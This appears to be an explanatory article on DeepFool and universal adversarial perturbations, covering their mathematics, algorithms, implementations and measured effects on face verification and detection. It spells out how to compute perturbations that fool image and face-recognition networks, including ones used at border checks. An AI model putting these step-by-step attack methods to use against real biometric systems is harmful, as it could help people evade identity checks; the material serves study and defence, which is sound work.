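# DeepFool and universal adversarial perturbations: how they are computed, how visible they are, and how image quality affects their detection

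## What an adversarial perturbation is and how face verification is scored

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In image recognition, the model is usually a deep neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations whose settings, called weights, are learned from examples. The change to the image is often too faint for a person to notice. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne developed two methods for computing such changes. DeepFool, from 2015, approximates the smallest change that makes a network relabel a particular image. The second method, from 2016, computes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that changes the network's label for most images when added to them.

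The group tested both methods on classifiers of everyday objects. In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) applied them to face recognition, where errors can affect passports, visas and police work. They reported that the two perturbations hardly affected verification and were harder to detect on MEDS, a face database they describe as higher in quality than another called PaSC. They believed image quality explained these results but did not test it separately. Judging the claim requires knowing how small the perturbations are, how much they harm verification, and how well a detector (a separate classifier that looks for tampering) can identify them. These are separate questions because a perturbation can ruin a match without being visible, or leave detectable traces without affecting verification.

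### Images, scores and boundaries

A digital image is a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, usually from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (Massoli, Carrara and colleagues, 2019) attacks a face network that takes a colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, the image is a point x in a space of 150,528 dimensions, a perturbation r is a displacement, and the perturbed image is x + r.

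A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of images where the top two scores are equal. The gradient of a score with respect to the pixels gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score changes as that value increases and the others stay fixed.

Two pixels are enough to show how these fit together. Take an image with values (100, 50) and a classifier with two classes:

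- cat score = 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 350
- dog score = 465 − x₁ − x₂ = 315

The label is "cat", which leads "dog" by 35. The gradients are (2, 3) for "cat" and (−1, −1) for "dog", so the lead grows by 3 for each unit added to the first pixel and by 4 for each unit added to the second. The image reaches the boundary when the lead falls to zero. Darkening both pixels by 5 removes the lead, since 3 × 5 + 4 × 5 = 35, and so does darkening the first by 4.2 and the second by 5.6. Darkening the pixels slightly more in either case changes the label to "dog".

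Which of these two changes is smaller depends on the norm, the rule for measuring length. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, √(r₁² + r₂²), and gives 7.07 for the even change and 7 for the uneven one. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and gives 5 for the even change and 5.6 for the uneven one. The uneven change is the smallest that reaches the boundary under ℓ2, because it puts more of the change where the slope is steeper, and the even change is the smallest under ℓ∞.

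The two norms can differ much more on real images. Shifting all 150,528 values by one grey level gives an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of about 388. Changing a single value by 200 makes both norms 200, so this one glaring dot is the smaller perturbation by the ℓ2 norm. For scale, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports that a whole photograph from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled object photographs, has an average ℓ2 norm of about 50,000 and an average ℓ∞ norm of about 250.

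Faint changes can also have a large effect partly because images have so many pixels. If a score depends on n values with an average slope of size m, shifting every value by ε in its most damaging direction moves the score by ε × m × n, while the ℓ∞ norm of the change stays at ε however large n gets. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument for linear models and proposed that deep networks behave linearly enough for it to apply to them too. Random noise lacks this effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the score mostly cancel. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested both kinds of change on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial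 changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

### Why gradients require white-box access

Programs compute gradients by backpropagation, which starts from the score and works backwards through the network's layers, multiplying the local slopes. Each step uses that layer's weights, so computing the exact gradient requires both the weights and the network's architecture (which layers it has and how they connect). An attacker who has both has white-box access. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with the black-box case, in which the attacker has only the outputs, like an ordinary user.

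An attacker without access to the network's internals can still estimate a gradient if the system reveals its scores, by changing one pixel value at a time and recording how the score changes. Done naively, this takes some 150,000 trials for one gradient of one image. If the system returns only a label, or only "match" or "no match", a tiny change to a pixel will usually leave the output the same. Attackers can also compute a perturbation on a network they do have and try it on another. Szegedy and colleagues found that this sometimes works.

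Goswami and colleagues describe DeepFool and universal perturbations as attacks that "utilize network architecture information". This distinguishes them from the cruder distortions in their tests, such as black grid lines or a bar across the eyes, which anyone can draw without knowing the network. The phrase is slightly imprecise, because computing a usable gradient also requires the network's weights. It also describes how a perturbation is made more than how it is applied. DeepFool has to compute gradients for every image, but a universal perturbation, once built, is simply added to each image.

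### From slow search to DeepFool

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for deep networks. For an image x and a wrong label l of their choosing, they looked for the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 norm such that the network gives x + r the label l and every pixel stays within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, because the condition on the label offers an optimiser nothing smooth to follow. They replaced it with a penalty. The program minimises

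c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is low when the network favours l, and c sets the price of a large perturbation. The optimiser they used, L-BFGS, improves a candidate step by step, and an outer search tries different values of c. Carlini and Wagner describe that outer search in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which also introduced attacks of their own, as a hunt for the value that yields an adversarial example at minimum distance. Each image thus costs a whole series of optimisations.

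The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs a single step:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

Here J is the loss that training minimizes, ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. In the two-pixel example, this is the even change, which lowers both pixels. Computing the perturbation takes one backward pass. With ε at 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, the method changed the label that GoogLeNet, an object classifier, gave to a photograph.

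Because the attacker picks ε beforehand, the gradient-sign step can fall short of the boundary or land far beyond it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes a method designed to be nearly as quick while staying close to the minimum perturbation. It treats the network as linear, takes a step, and repeats. On one network for small colour images, the search by Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds per image, the gradient-sign step 0.18 seconds and DeepFool 1.1 seconds. A year later, the universal method used DeepFool to compute steps on many images and added them up into one pattern.

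### Scoring face verification

All of these methods aim to change the class label a model assigns. Face verification compares two pictures and decides whether they show the same person, without choosing from a list of classes. An airport gate does this when it checks a traveller against a passport photo. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, distinguish this one-to-one comparison from identification, the one-to-many task of finding out who somebody is.

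A typical system finds and aligns the face in each of two pictures, then runs each face through a network that outputs an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The network is trained so that embeddings are more similar when the pictures show the same person. The system then compares the two embeddings, u and v, often using the cosine of the angle between them, (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). This score is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and near 0 when they are almost perpendicular. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system reports a match.

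The choice of τ trades one kind of mistake against another, and two rates record the result:

- False accept rate (FAR) at τ = different-person pairs scoring above τ ÷ all different-person pairs
- Genuine accept rate (GAR) at τ = same-person pairs scoring above τ ÷ all same-person pairs

Lowering the threshold raises both the GAR and the FAR, so a GAR means little without its FAR. Testers fix the FAR first. Given 10,000 different-person pairs and a target of 1%, they set the threshold τ so that 100 of those pairs are accepted, then measure the share of same-person pairs accepted at the same threshold. That share is the GAR at 1% FAR, which Goswami and colleagues report. Real deployments may be stricter. *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks* (2023) sets its thresholds at a false match rate of 0.1%, following a recommendation by Frontex, the European Union's border agency.

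Goswami and colleagues tested perturbations on VGG-Face, a network that Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2015) introduced in *Deep Face Recognition*. On unperturbed images, its GAR at 1% FAR was 78.4% on MEDS and 54.3% on PaSC, so it rejected about a fifth of genuine pairs on MEDS and almost half on PaSC. The harm an attack does is the further drop from these scores.

A perturbation can cause that drop in two ways. It may lower the scores of same-person pairs. It may also raise the scores of different-person pairs, so a tester who keeps the FAR at 1% has to raise the threshold, and some same-person pairs that used to pass now fail.

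### When a changed label leaves the match intact

Developers can train a face network as a classifier over a fixed set of people (2,622 for VGG-Face), then drop the final scoring layer and use its inputs as the embedding. An attack such as DeepFool works on the class scores, changing the image until a different training identity scores highest. For a traveller who was not in the training set, the original label already belongs to someone else, the closest match among the training identities. Changing that label to another person's may take only a very small shift in the embedding, and a pair of images that scored well above the verification threshold can still match after the shift.

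Massoli and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took a strong face network, trained a new scoring layer on it for 500 identities, and attacked that classifier with the method of Carlini and Wagner, which, like DeepFool, searches for a small ℓ2 change that flips a label. To test verification, they took pairs of pictures showing the same person, replaced one picture in each pair with an attacked version that the classifier assigned to somebody else, and counted how many pairs fell below the matching threshold. For comparison, they ran a second attack that ignores labels while optimising and moves the picture's embedding towards that of another person's picture. An attack is "targeted" if the attacker chose the wrong identity in advance and "untargeted" if any wrong identity would do.

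| Attack | Same-person pairs rejected before | Same-person pairs rejected after |
|---|---|---|
| On class scores, untargeted | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| On class scores, targeted | 4.0% | 17.1% |
| On the embedding, untargeted | 4.1% | 12.5% |
| On the embedding, targeted | 4.3% | 26.2% |

*The embedding attacks could change each pixel value by up to 10.*

The attack in the top row is the closest to DeepFool, which is also untargeted in its standard form. Every attacked picture in that row had a new label, yet 93.8% of the pairs still matched. Massoli and colleagues attribute the weakness of untargeted attacks to their stopping as soon as the identity changes. The contrast was sharper for impersonation, where the attacker wants two different people to match. The targeted embedding attack raised the share of such pairs above the threshold from 4.4% to 93.6%, while the untargeted attack on class scores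 raised it from 8.0% to 9.3%.

So a perturbation can meet its own criterion for success and still barely change verification results, whatever the quality of the photographs. This is a rival explanation for any small effect on MEDS, though these numbers do not transfer directly because Massoli and colleagues used a different attack, a different network and a more lenient threshold. They set the threshold at the equal error rate, where false accepts and false rejects are equally common, which was around 4% in their system. Holding false accepts to 1% would have required a higher threshold, leaving more genuine pairs just above it and making a perturbation more likely to change the result.

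## How DeepFool computes a near-minimal perturbation

DeepFool estimates, one image at a time, how far an image lies from the nearest image that the network labels differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this distance the robustness of the classifier at the point x:

Δ(x) = the smallest ‖r‖₂ such that label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

To compare whole networks, they divide Δ(x) by the norm of the image and average the result over many images. The definition uses the network's current label, even if that label is wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that an attacker has no need to change a photograph the network already misclassifies, and that moving it to the nearest boundary might even correct the mistake.

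If a tie between the top two scores counts as a changed label, the smallest perturbation that changes the label ends exactly on the decision boundary. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) prove this by contradiction in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose the shortest successful perturbation r moved the image x past the boundary. The scores vary continuously along the path from x to x + r, so the top two must tie somewhere before x + r. The image at that point is closer to x, so r was not the shortest.

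Finding the nearest boundary point is much harder, because a deep network's boundary can curve and finding one crossing does not rule out a closer one in another direction. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) notes that even checking simple statements about a network's inputs and outputs can be NP-hard. Exact methods therefore become too slow in practice as networks grow. DeepFool avoids this difficulty by using linear classifiers, for which the same problem has an exact solution.

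### The exact solution for two classes

With two classes, a single function is enough:

f(x) = w · x + b

The classifier computes f(x) = w · x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value, w · x is the weighted sum of the pixel values, and b is a constant. It picks one class when f(x) is positive and the other when f(x) is negative. The gradient of f is w everywhere. The boundary, where f(x) = 0, is a line if the image has two pixels and a flat surface, or hyperplane, if it has more.

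A perturbation r changes the score by w · r, so it reaches the boundary when w · r = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w · r is at most ‖w‖ ‖r‖, so r must have a length of at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖. It can be that short only if it runs parallel to w. Together these conditions leave one solution:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

This is the projection of x onto the boundary, the straight path that meets it at a right angle.

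If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and an image has pixel values x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Since ‖w‖ is √(9 + 16) = 5, the boundary is 20 / 5 = 4 away. The perturbation is −20/25 × (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. It moves the image to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. Changing only one pixel would require a longer perturbation, with length 6.67 for the first pixel or 5 for the second.

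The score must be divided by the slope, ‖w‖, to give the distance to the boundary. If we multiply w and b by 10, the score rises from 20 to 200, but ‖w‖ also rises from 5 to 50, so the boundary is still 4 away.

### Choosing among many classes

Suppose a network with many classes labels an image "cat". Each other class k has a boundary where its score f_k equals the cat score, and DeepFool has to find the boundary nearest the image. In a linear classifier, these boundaries are flat and together enclose the region of images labelled "cat".

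The two-class formula gives the distance to each boundary, with the score gap in place of f and the difference between the gradients in place of w:

distance to class k = (f_cat − f_k) / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_cat‖

The smallest of these distances is Δ(x). Any perturbation that changes the label must make at least one rival class score at least as high as "cat", so it cannot be shorter than the distance to that class's boundary. A perturbation straight to the nearest boundary has length Δ(x).

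The nearest boundary need not belong to the runner-up. Suppose the scores are 10 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 7 for "fox":

| Rival class | Score gap | Norm of gradient difference | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fox | 3 | 3 | 1 |

"Dog" is the runner-up, but "fox" can gain on "cat" three times as fast for the same amount of change. A perturbation of length 1 closes the whole gap to "fox", while the gap to "dog" can shrink by at most 1. DeepFool therefore heads for "fox", with the perturbation

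r = (f_cat − f_fox) w′ / ‖w′‖², where w′ = ∇f_fox − ∇f_cat

There is no minus sign this time because w′ already points in the direction that favours "fox".

### The loop for a real network

The gradients of a deep network change from one image to the next, so a single projection usually misses the boundary. DeepFool approximates each score near the current image by its tangent, f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · r, and solves the linear problem for that approximation. It then moves the image and repeats the calculation there:

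1. Record the network's label for the original image x₀.
2. At the current image xᵢ, compute the class scores and their gradients.
3. For every class except the original one, divide the score gap by the norm of the gradient difference. Pick the class with the smallest ratio.
4. Add the perturbation rᵢ that projects xᵢ onto the linearized boundary of that class.
5. If the network still gives the original label, go back to step 2.
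6. Otherwise, add up all the rᵢ and multiply the total by 1.02.

Step 3 can pick a different class each round, and the attacker cannot choose which wrong label results. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the loop typically ended in fewer than three rounds.

Each round takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, because every class needs its own gradient. Brau and colleagues calculate that DeepFool needs 2CK passes through the network, forward or backward, for C classes and K rounds. For VGG-Face, with 2,622 training identities, three rounds would take nearly 16,000 passes. Programmers usually reduce this number. CleverHans, a software library of adversarial attacks, by default checks only the ten highest-scoring classes and stops after at most 50 rounds. If the nearest boundary belongs to a class outside those ten, it returns a longer perturbation than necessary.

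The size of DeepFool's step also depends on the type of score it uses. *deepfool.py*, a PyTorch implementation, calls for the network's raw scores, before the softmax function converts them into probabilities. Suppose "cat" leads its only rival by 10 in raw score, and the lead falls by 1 for each unit of distance. The boundary is 10 units away, and one DeepFool step lands on it. Expressed as probabilities, the lead is 0.9999 and falls by only about 0.000091 per unit, because the probabilities hardly change when one of them is close to 1. DeepFool divides the lead by the rate at which it falls, so using probabilities would give a step of about 11,000 units.

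### Why the total is multiplied by 1.02

With one pixel and two classes, the loop is Newton's method, the standard way of finding where a function equals zero. Each round replaces x with x − f(x) / f′(x), where f′ is the slope. Take f(x) = x² − 4 and start from x = 5, where the score is positive. The nearest boundary is at x = 2, and the slope is 2x:

- 5 − 21 / 10 = 2.9
- 2.9 − 4.41 / 5.8 ≈ 2.14
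- 2.14 − 0.58 / 4.28 ≈ 2.005

The next value is above 2 by about 0.000005. The sequence keeps getting closer to 2 but stays above it, because each round turns a distance of x − 2 into (x − 2)² / (2x), which is always positive. The curve bends upwards, so its tangent lies below it and reaches zero before the curve does. In exact arithmetic, the label would never change, so the loop would never end.

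Multiplying the sum of the steps by 1.02 solves this. The sum is almost −3, and 1.02 times that is about −3.06, which puts x at about 1.94, on the other side of the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the factor because they found that the loop often converged to a point on the boundary.

Implementations apply the factor at different points. CleverHans adds 0.00001 to every score gap, which lets the loop finish, and then enlarges the total perturbation by 2%. Without its clipping to a fixed pixel range, it would end the example at about 1.94. *deepfool.py* applies the factor inside the loop and computes the next gradient at the enlarged image. Each step is 2% longer, but later steps can correct for the excess, so the same example ends at about 1.9999. One implementation of DeepFool can therefore push an image hundreds of times further past the boundary than another.

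DeepFool needs so few rounds because it is a form of Newton's method, which converges quickly. In the example, the distance to the boundary shrank from 3 to 0.9, then 0.14, then 0.005. With many pixels, the single equation f(x) = 0 has many solutions, and DeepFool takes the shortest step that solves its linearized form. This variant of Newton's method is called the normal flow method.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, state that the two-class loop converges to the boundary if the gradient does not change too quickly or become too short and the starting image is close enough to the boundary. Real networks may not meet these conditions. When DeepFool found no small perturbation for an image, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, added random noise to the image and ran DeepFool again,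 until it succeeded.

### The version for the ℓ∞ norm

DeepFool can also minimize the largest change to any pixel value. As in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, shifting every value by ε in its most damaging direction moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. Setting this equal to |f(x)| gives the two-class solution:

r = −f(x) sign(w) / ‖w‖₁

In the example with w = (3, 4) and a score of 20, ‖w‖₁ is 7, so both pixels fall by 20 / 7 = 2.86. This is less than the 3.2 by which the ℓ2 solution changed the second pixel, but the ℓ2 length rises from 4 to 4.04.

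With many classes, the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool divides each score gap by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient difference, which can change which boundary is nearest. Suppose one rival class has a gap of 4 and a gradient difference of (4, 0), and another has a gap of 5 and a gradient difference of (3, 3). The ℓ2 distances are 1 and 1.18, so the ℓ2 version moves towards the first class. The ℓ∞ distances are 1 and 0.83, so the ℓ∞ version moves towards the second, whose score gap depends on both pixels.

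Each step has the form of a fast gradient sign step, except that DeepFool calculates ε from the score gap and recomputes the gradient afterward. A pixel's value may increase in one step and decrease in the next, so the total change may differ in size between pixels.

### Why the result is only an upper bound

A perturbation that changes the label shows that the minimum is no longer than that perturbation, but a shorter one may exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy, meaning that it takes the best step available at each iteration, and that it is not guaranteed to find the minimum. They believed from their experiments that the results were good approximations. Simple functions show two ways in which it can miss the minimum.

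DeepFool can step well past the decision boundary. Suppose the classifier's score is f(x) = 5x − x², which is positive between 0 and 5, and the starting point is x = 2. The score there is 6 and the slope is 1, so the first step is −6 and takes x to −4. The label has changed, so the loop stops. The nearest boundary, at 0, was only 2 away, so the perturbation is three times as long as necessary. This happens because the curve bends downwards, so its tangent lies above it and reaches zero farther from the starting point.

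The perturbation can also go in the wrong direction. For example, if the score is the product of two pixel values, x₁x₂, and the image starts at (2, 1), the shortest way to the boundary is to reduce only the second pixel, by 1. But the gradient at the start is (1, 2), so the first step changes both pixels and leads to (1.6, 0.2). The second step leads to about (1.575, 0.003). The total perturbation is roughly (−0.425, −1), with a length of 1.09 instead of 1. DeepFool takes the shortest step from the current image each time, so later steps don't undo the needless change to the first pixel.

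Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues looked for both errors in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. To detect overshooting, they shrank DeepFool's perturbations and counted how many still changed the label. If the perturbations ended at the boundary, the count would drop sharply as soon as the shrinking began. For ResNet-18, it dropped sharply only at around 90% of the original length. The factor of 1.02 can account for only about two of those ten percentage points. A line search easily corrects this error by trying shorter versions of the same perturbation and keeping the shortest that still changes the label.

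An error in the perturbation's direction is harder to correct. A minimal perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's perpendicular is 1. In the example with two pixels it is 0.92. On CIFAR-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.89 for LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.21 and 0.14 for two much deeper networks. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees, so that perturbation was nearly parallel to the boundary where it crossed. The belief that DeepFool closely approximates the minimal perturbation is therefore better supported for simple networks than for deep ones, and later attacks have found perturbations less than half as long on some deep networks.

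A short DeepFool perturbation shows that the network is fragile at that image, but a long one may mean either that the decision boundary is far away or that DeepFool missed a shorter perturbation. Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track how the boundary moves during training. Computing the exact distance to the boundary was intractable, so they chose DeepFool because it gives a reasonable upper bound.

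### What stopping at the boundary implies

Because DeepFool stops once the label has changed, the network often only just misclassifies the result. In the linear example, the score was 20 before the attack. Adding the perturbation, multiplied by 1.02, moves the image to (0.552, 0.736), where the score is −0.4. The classifier now gives the other label, but by a margin one-fiftieth of the original. Overshooting on a curved function can produce a wider margin, but DeepFool is not designed to do so. A face network can narrowly classify the perturbed image as another training identity while the image still matches the original person in verification, as Massoli and colleagues found with a similar attack.

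Small later changes to the image can also erase a narrow lead. Brau and colleagues note that a usable image must have pixel values that are whole grey levels within the legal range, two conditions missing from the basic problem. Adding these conditions can lengthen the minimal perturbation but never shorten it. If a program ignores them during the search and then rounds the pixel values to save the file, the rounding may push the image back across the boundary. Resizing or compressing the image could do the same.

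DeepFool also has no fixed limit on the size of a perturbation, so a wider lead makes the attack larger without preventing it. Suppose a network gives a sharp portrait twice the lead it gives a blurred one, with the same gradients. In the linear case, DeepFool's perturbation for the sharp portrait is twice as long, and both labels change. If verification still holds up better on sharp portraits, the reason must be what happens to the embeddings and the threshold, or a failure of the loop on those images.

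DeepFool's calculation does not account for visibility or detection. A change in smooth skin and an identical change in hair have the same ℓ2 norm, although a viewer might notice only one of them. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples - A Complete Characterisation of the Phenomenon*, observe that the demand for small perturbations comes from the research literature. Earlier attacks on spam filters could alter every character of an email. Serban et al. argue that small and large perturbations have the same impact on security, since a machine cannot tell them apart.

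That argument applies to a classifier that outputs only a label, but a separate detector could learn to tell perturbed images from clean ones. DeepFool computes its gradients from the attacked network alone, so it has no way to avoid the patterns such a detector uses. A smaller perturbation is a weaker signal for the detector, but it may still have a regular structure that photographs lack.

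## How universal perturbations are built and why one can fool most images

DeepFool starts from a required result, a changed label, and looks for a short perturbation that achieves it. The universal method starts from a size limit and looks for a single pattern v, within that limit, that changes the labels of enough images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define the goal with two constraints:

1. ‖v‖ ≤ ξ
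2. label(x + v) ≠ label(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of images x

The attacker chooses both ξ and δ. In the group's main experiments, the limit ξ was 2,000 for the ℓ2 norm and 10 for the ℓ∞ norm, each about 4% of the norm of an average photograph. δ is the largest share of images that may keep their labels, so δ = 0.2 requires a fooling rate of at least 80%. The second constraint covers every natural image the network might receive. Nobody can test them all, so the algorithm measures the fooling rate on a finite set, and the experimenters then check the pattern on other images.

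*BackWeak* (2025), a paper on planting hidden triggers in networks, uses the same two constraints and also requires the pixel values of x + v to stay within their valid range.

### Building the pattern

The algorithm needs a set of sample images. For ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training images, an average of ten per class. The pattern v starts at zero and grows as the algorithm works through the set:

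1. Take the next image x and add the current pattern v.
2. If the network already gives x + v a different label from x, move on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from x + v to find the extra step Δv that changes the label.
4. Replace v with v + Δv.
5. If v is now larger than ξ, replace it with the nearest pattern within the limit.
6. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on the whole set. Stop if it has reached 1 − δ, and otherwise go through the set again.

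Step 5 is a projection. Suppose the limit is 10 in the ℓ∞ norm, the pattern so far is (6, −3), and the next image needs the extra change (8, 1). The sum is (14, −2). Only the first value exceeds the limit, so the projection cuts it to 10 and gives (10, −2). With an ℓ2 limit of 10, the projection would instead shrink both values by the same factor. The length of (14, −2) is about 14.14, so the result would be about (9.9, −1.4).

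The projection can undo the label change that the DeepFool step achieved. If the boundary near the new image is flat, DeepFool's step (8, 1) meets it at a right angle, and a pattern must satisfy 8v₁ + v₂ ≥ 110 to change the label. The sum (14, −2) gives 110, but the projected pattern gives 78. No pattern within the limit can change this image's label, because even (10, 10) gives only 90.

The same projection can leave another image across its boundary. Suppose (6, −3) was the DeepFool step for the first image in the set. That image changes label when 6v₁ − 3v₂ ≥ 45, and the projected perturbation (10, −2) gives 66. In other cases, a step for one image pushes an earlier one back to its original label, so the algorithm makes several passes, though it isn't guaranteed to reach the target fooling rate.

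Universal perturbations have a size limit, so the strength of an image's original classification matters more for them than for DeepFool. DeepFool can take a longer step for a sharp portrait classified by a wide margin than for a blurred one classified by a narrow margin. A universal perturbation already at its limit cannot grow, so it may change the blurred portrait's label but not the sharp one's. Image quality could therefore affect a universal perturbation's fooling rate even if it had no effect on DeepFool's.

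### Small enough, but not the smallest

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stress that their algorithm does not look for the smallest universal perturbation. It accepts any perturbation that meets both constraints and has no step to shorten one that is already within the limit. A norm of 2,000 therefore reflects the attacker's choice of ξ, not the distance from images to the boundary, which the length of a DeepFool perturbation estimates.

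There are also many such patterns for the same network. Shuffling the sample images and running the algorithm again produced a different pattern each time. Five patterns for GoogLeNet looked alike but were nearly perpendicular, since the cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1.

DeepFool's shortest step may not be the best one for building a universal perturbation. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes the original algorithm as slow because it processes one image at a time. It also reports that Dai and Shu sped up the algorithm and raised the fooling rate by 9% by choosing steps that pointed in a similar direction to the previous one instead of the shortest steps.

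Only building the pattern requires white-box access. Anyone with a finished pattern can add it to a new photograph without knowing anything about the network.

### Why random patterns of the same size fail

A universal pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, on 85% of the validation images. Random patterns with the same norm fooled it on only 10%.

The gap follows from the number of dimensions. To cross a flat boundary, a perturbation has to move the image far enough along the boundary's perpendicular, or normal. In d dimensions, a random vector of length R typically moves the image only about R/√d in any given direction, so it needs a length of around √d × ‖r‖ to cross a boundary at distance ‖r‖. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put this length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. Since √d is about 390 for these images, the boundary must typically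 be about 50 away. The universal pattern is some 40 times as long as the shortest perturbation for one image, but only a tenth as long as the random noise needed to have the same effect.

If the boundary normals near different images pointed in unrelated directions, a pattern aimed at one image's boundary would work no better than random noise on the others, and no single pattern could do much better than noise overall. The success of the universal pattern suggests that the normals are related.

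The group also scaled several other patterns to similar lengths, including a DeepFool perturbation for one image and the sum of the perturbations for the whole sample set. All of them fooled far fewer images than the universal pattern. The sum's poor result shows that adding up perturbations is not enough. The universal algorithm calculates each step with the current pattern added to the image, and skips images that the pattern already fools.

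### Boundary directions that images share

To look for related normals to the decision boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a minimal perturbation r(x) for each of n validation images. A minimal perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so it points along the normal at that point. They scaled each perturbation to length 1 and used the results as the columns of a matrix N.

The singular values of N show how widely the normals spread. The first singular vector is the direction along which the normals' squared components have the largest sum, and each later one is the direction with the largest sum among those perpendicular to the earlier ones. Each singular value is the square root of the sum along its direction. For example, the normals (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have squared horizontal components that add up to 2.28 and squared vertical components that add up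 to 0.72, so the singular values are 1.51 and 0.85. If the three normals had no preferred direction, both values would be 1.22.

For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals lie on one line, so only one singular value is above zero. For CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. Most of CaffeNet's normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

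The group then drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images not used in the calculation. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. This is good evidence that the shared directions are a property of the network and not just of the images used to find them, which helps explain why a pattern built from a small sample works on new images.

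The universal pattern fooled more than twice as many images as a random direction from the subspace did, so the test does not show that these directions account for the pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap to their algorithm, which chooses a good direction instead of a random one. They claim only that universal perturbations are "partly due" to the low-dimensional subspace. The normals are also approximate, because DeepFool's perturbations do not always meet the boundary at a right angle, particularly in deep networks.

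Singular values also don't depend on the signs of the normals. Two images with normals (1, 0) and (−1, 0) count as sharing a direction, but a pattern that pushes one towards its boundary pushes the other away. A balanced linear classifier with two classes has only one normal direction, yet a single pattern can fool only half the images. A rough calculation suggests that this limit matters for CaffeNet. If all the normals lay in the 100-dimensional subspace, a random vector of length 2,000 in that subspace would typically move an image about 200 along its normal, far more than the 50 needed. But half of these movements would be in the wrong direction and some would be too short, so only about 40% of images would cross a flat boundary. Reaching 85% would require something beyond flat boundaries and random signs.

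### Curved boundaries

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) first proves a result for flat boundaries. Suppose every image is at distance 1 from its boundary and all the normals lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then there is a vector v of length at most √(e × m) / δ (e ≈ 2.718) such that adding or subtracting v changes the label for at least a share 1 − δ of images. The proof picks v at random from the subspace and shows that, on average, it changes the label for a large enough share of images, so at least one vector must do so.

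This bound is too loose to explain the experiments. The group notes that, for deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, m would be at least 1,000, and the bound for a fooling rate of 80% would be at least 260 times the distance to the boundary. At a distance of 50, that is about 13,000, but 2,000 was enough in practice. The result also lets the attacker choose v or −v for each image, which a universal perturbation does not allow.

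Curvature can remove both difficulties. Suppose an image is inside a circular boundary of radius 25, at distance 1 from the boundary and so 24 from the centre. If the image moves at a right angle to the shortest path to the boundary, it reaches the circle after 7 units, since 24² + 7² = 25². Moving 7 units the opposite way also reaches the circle. A flat boundary would run parallel to this movement, so the image would never reach it. A boundary that bends around the image, as the circle does, has positive curvature. A sharper bend shortens the sideways movement, to only 3 units if the radius is 5.

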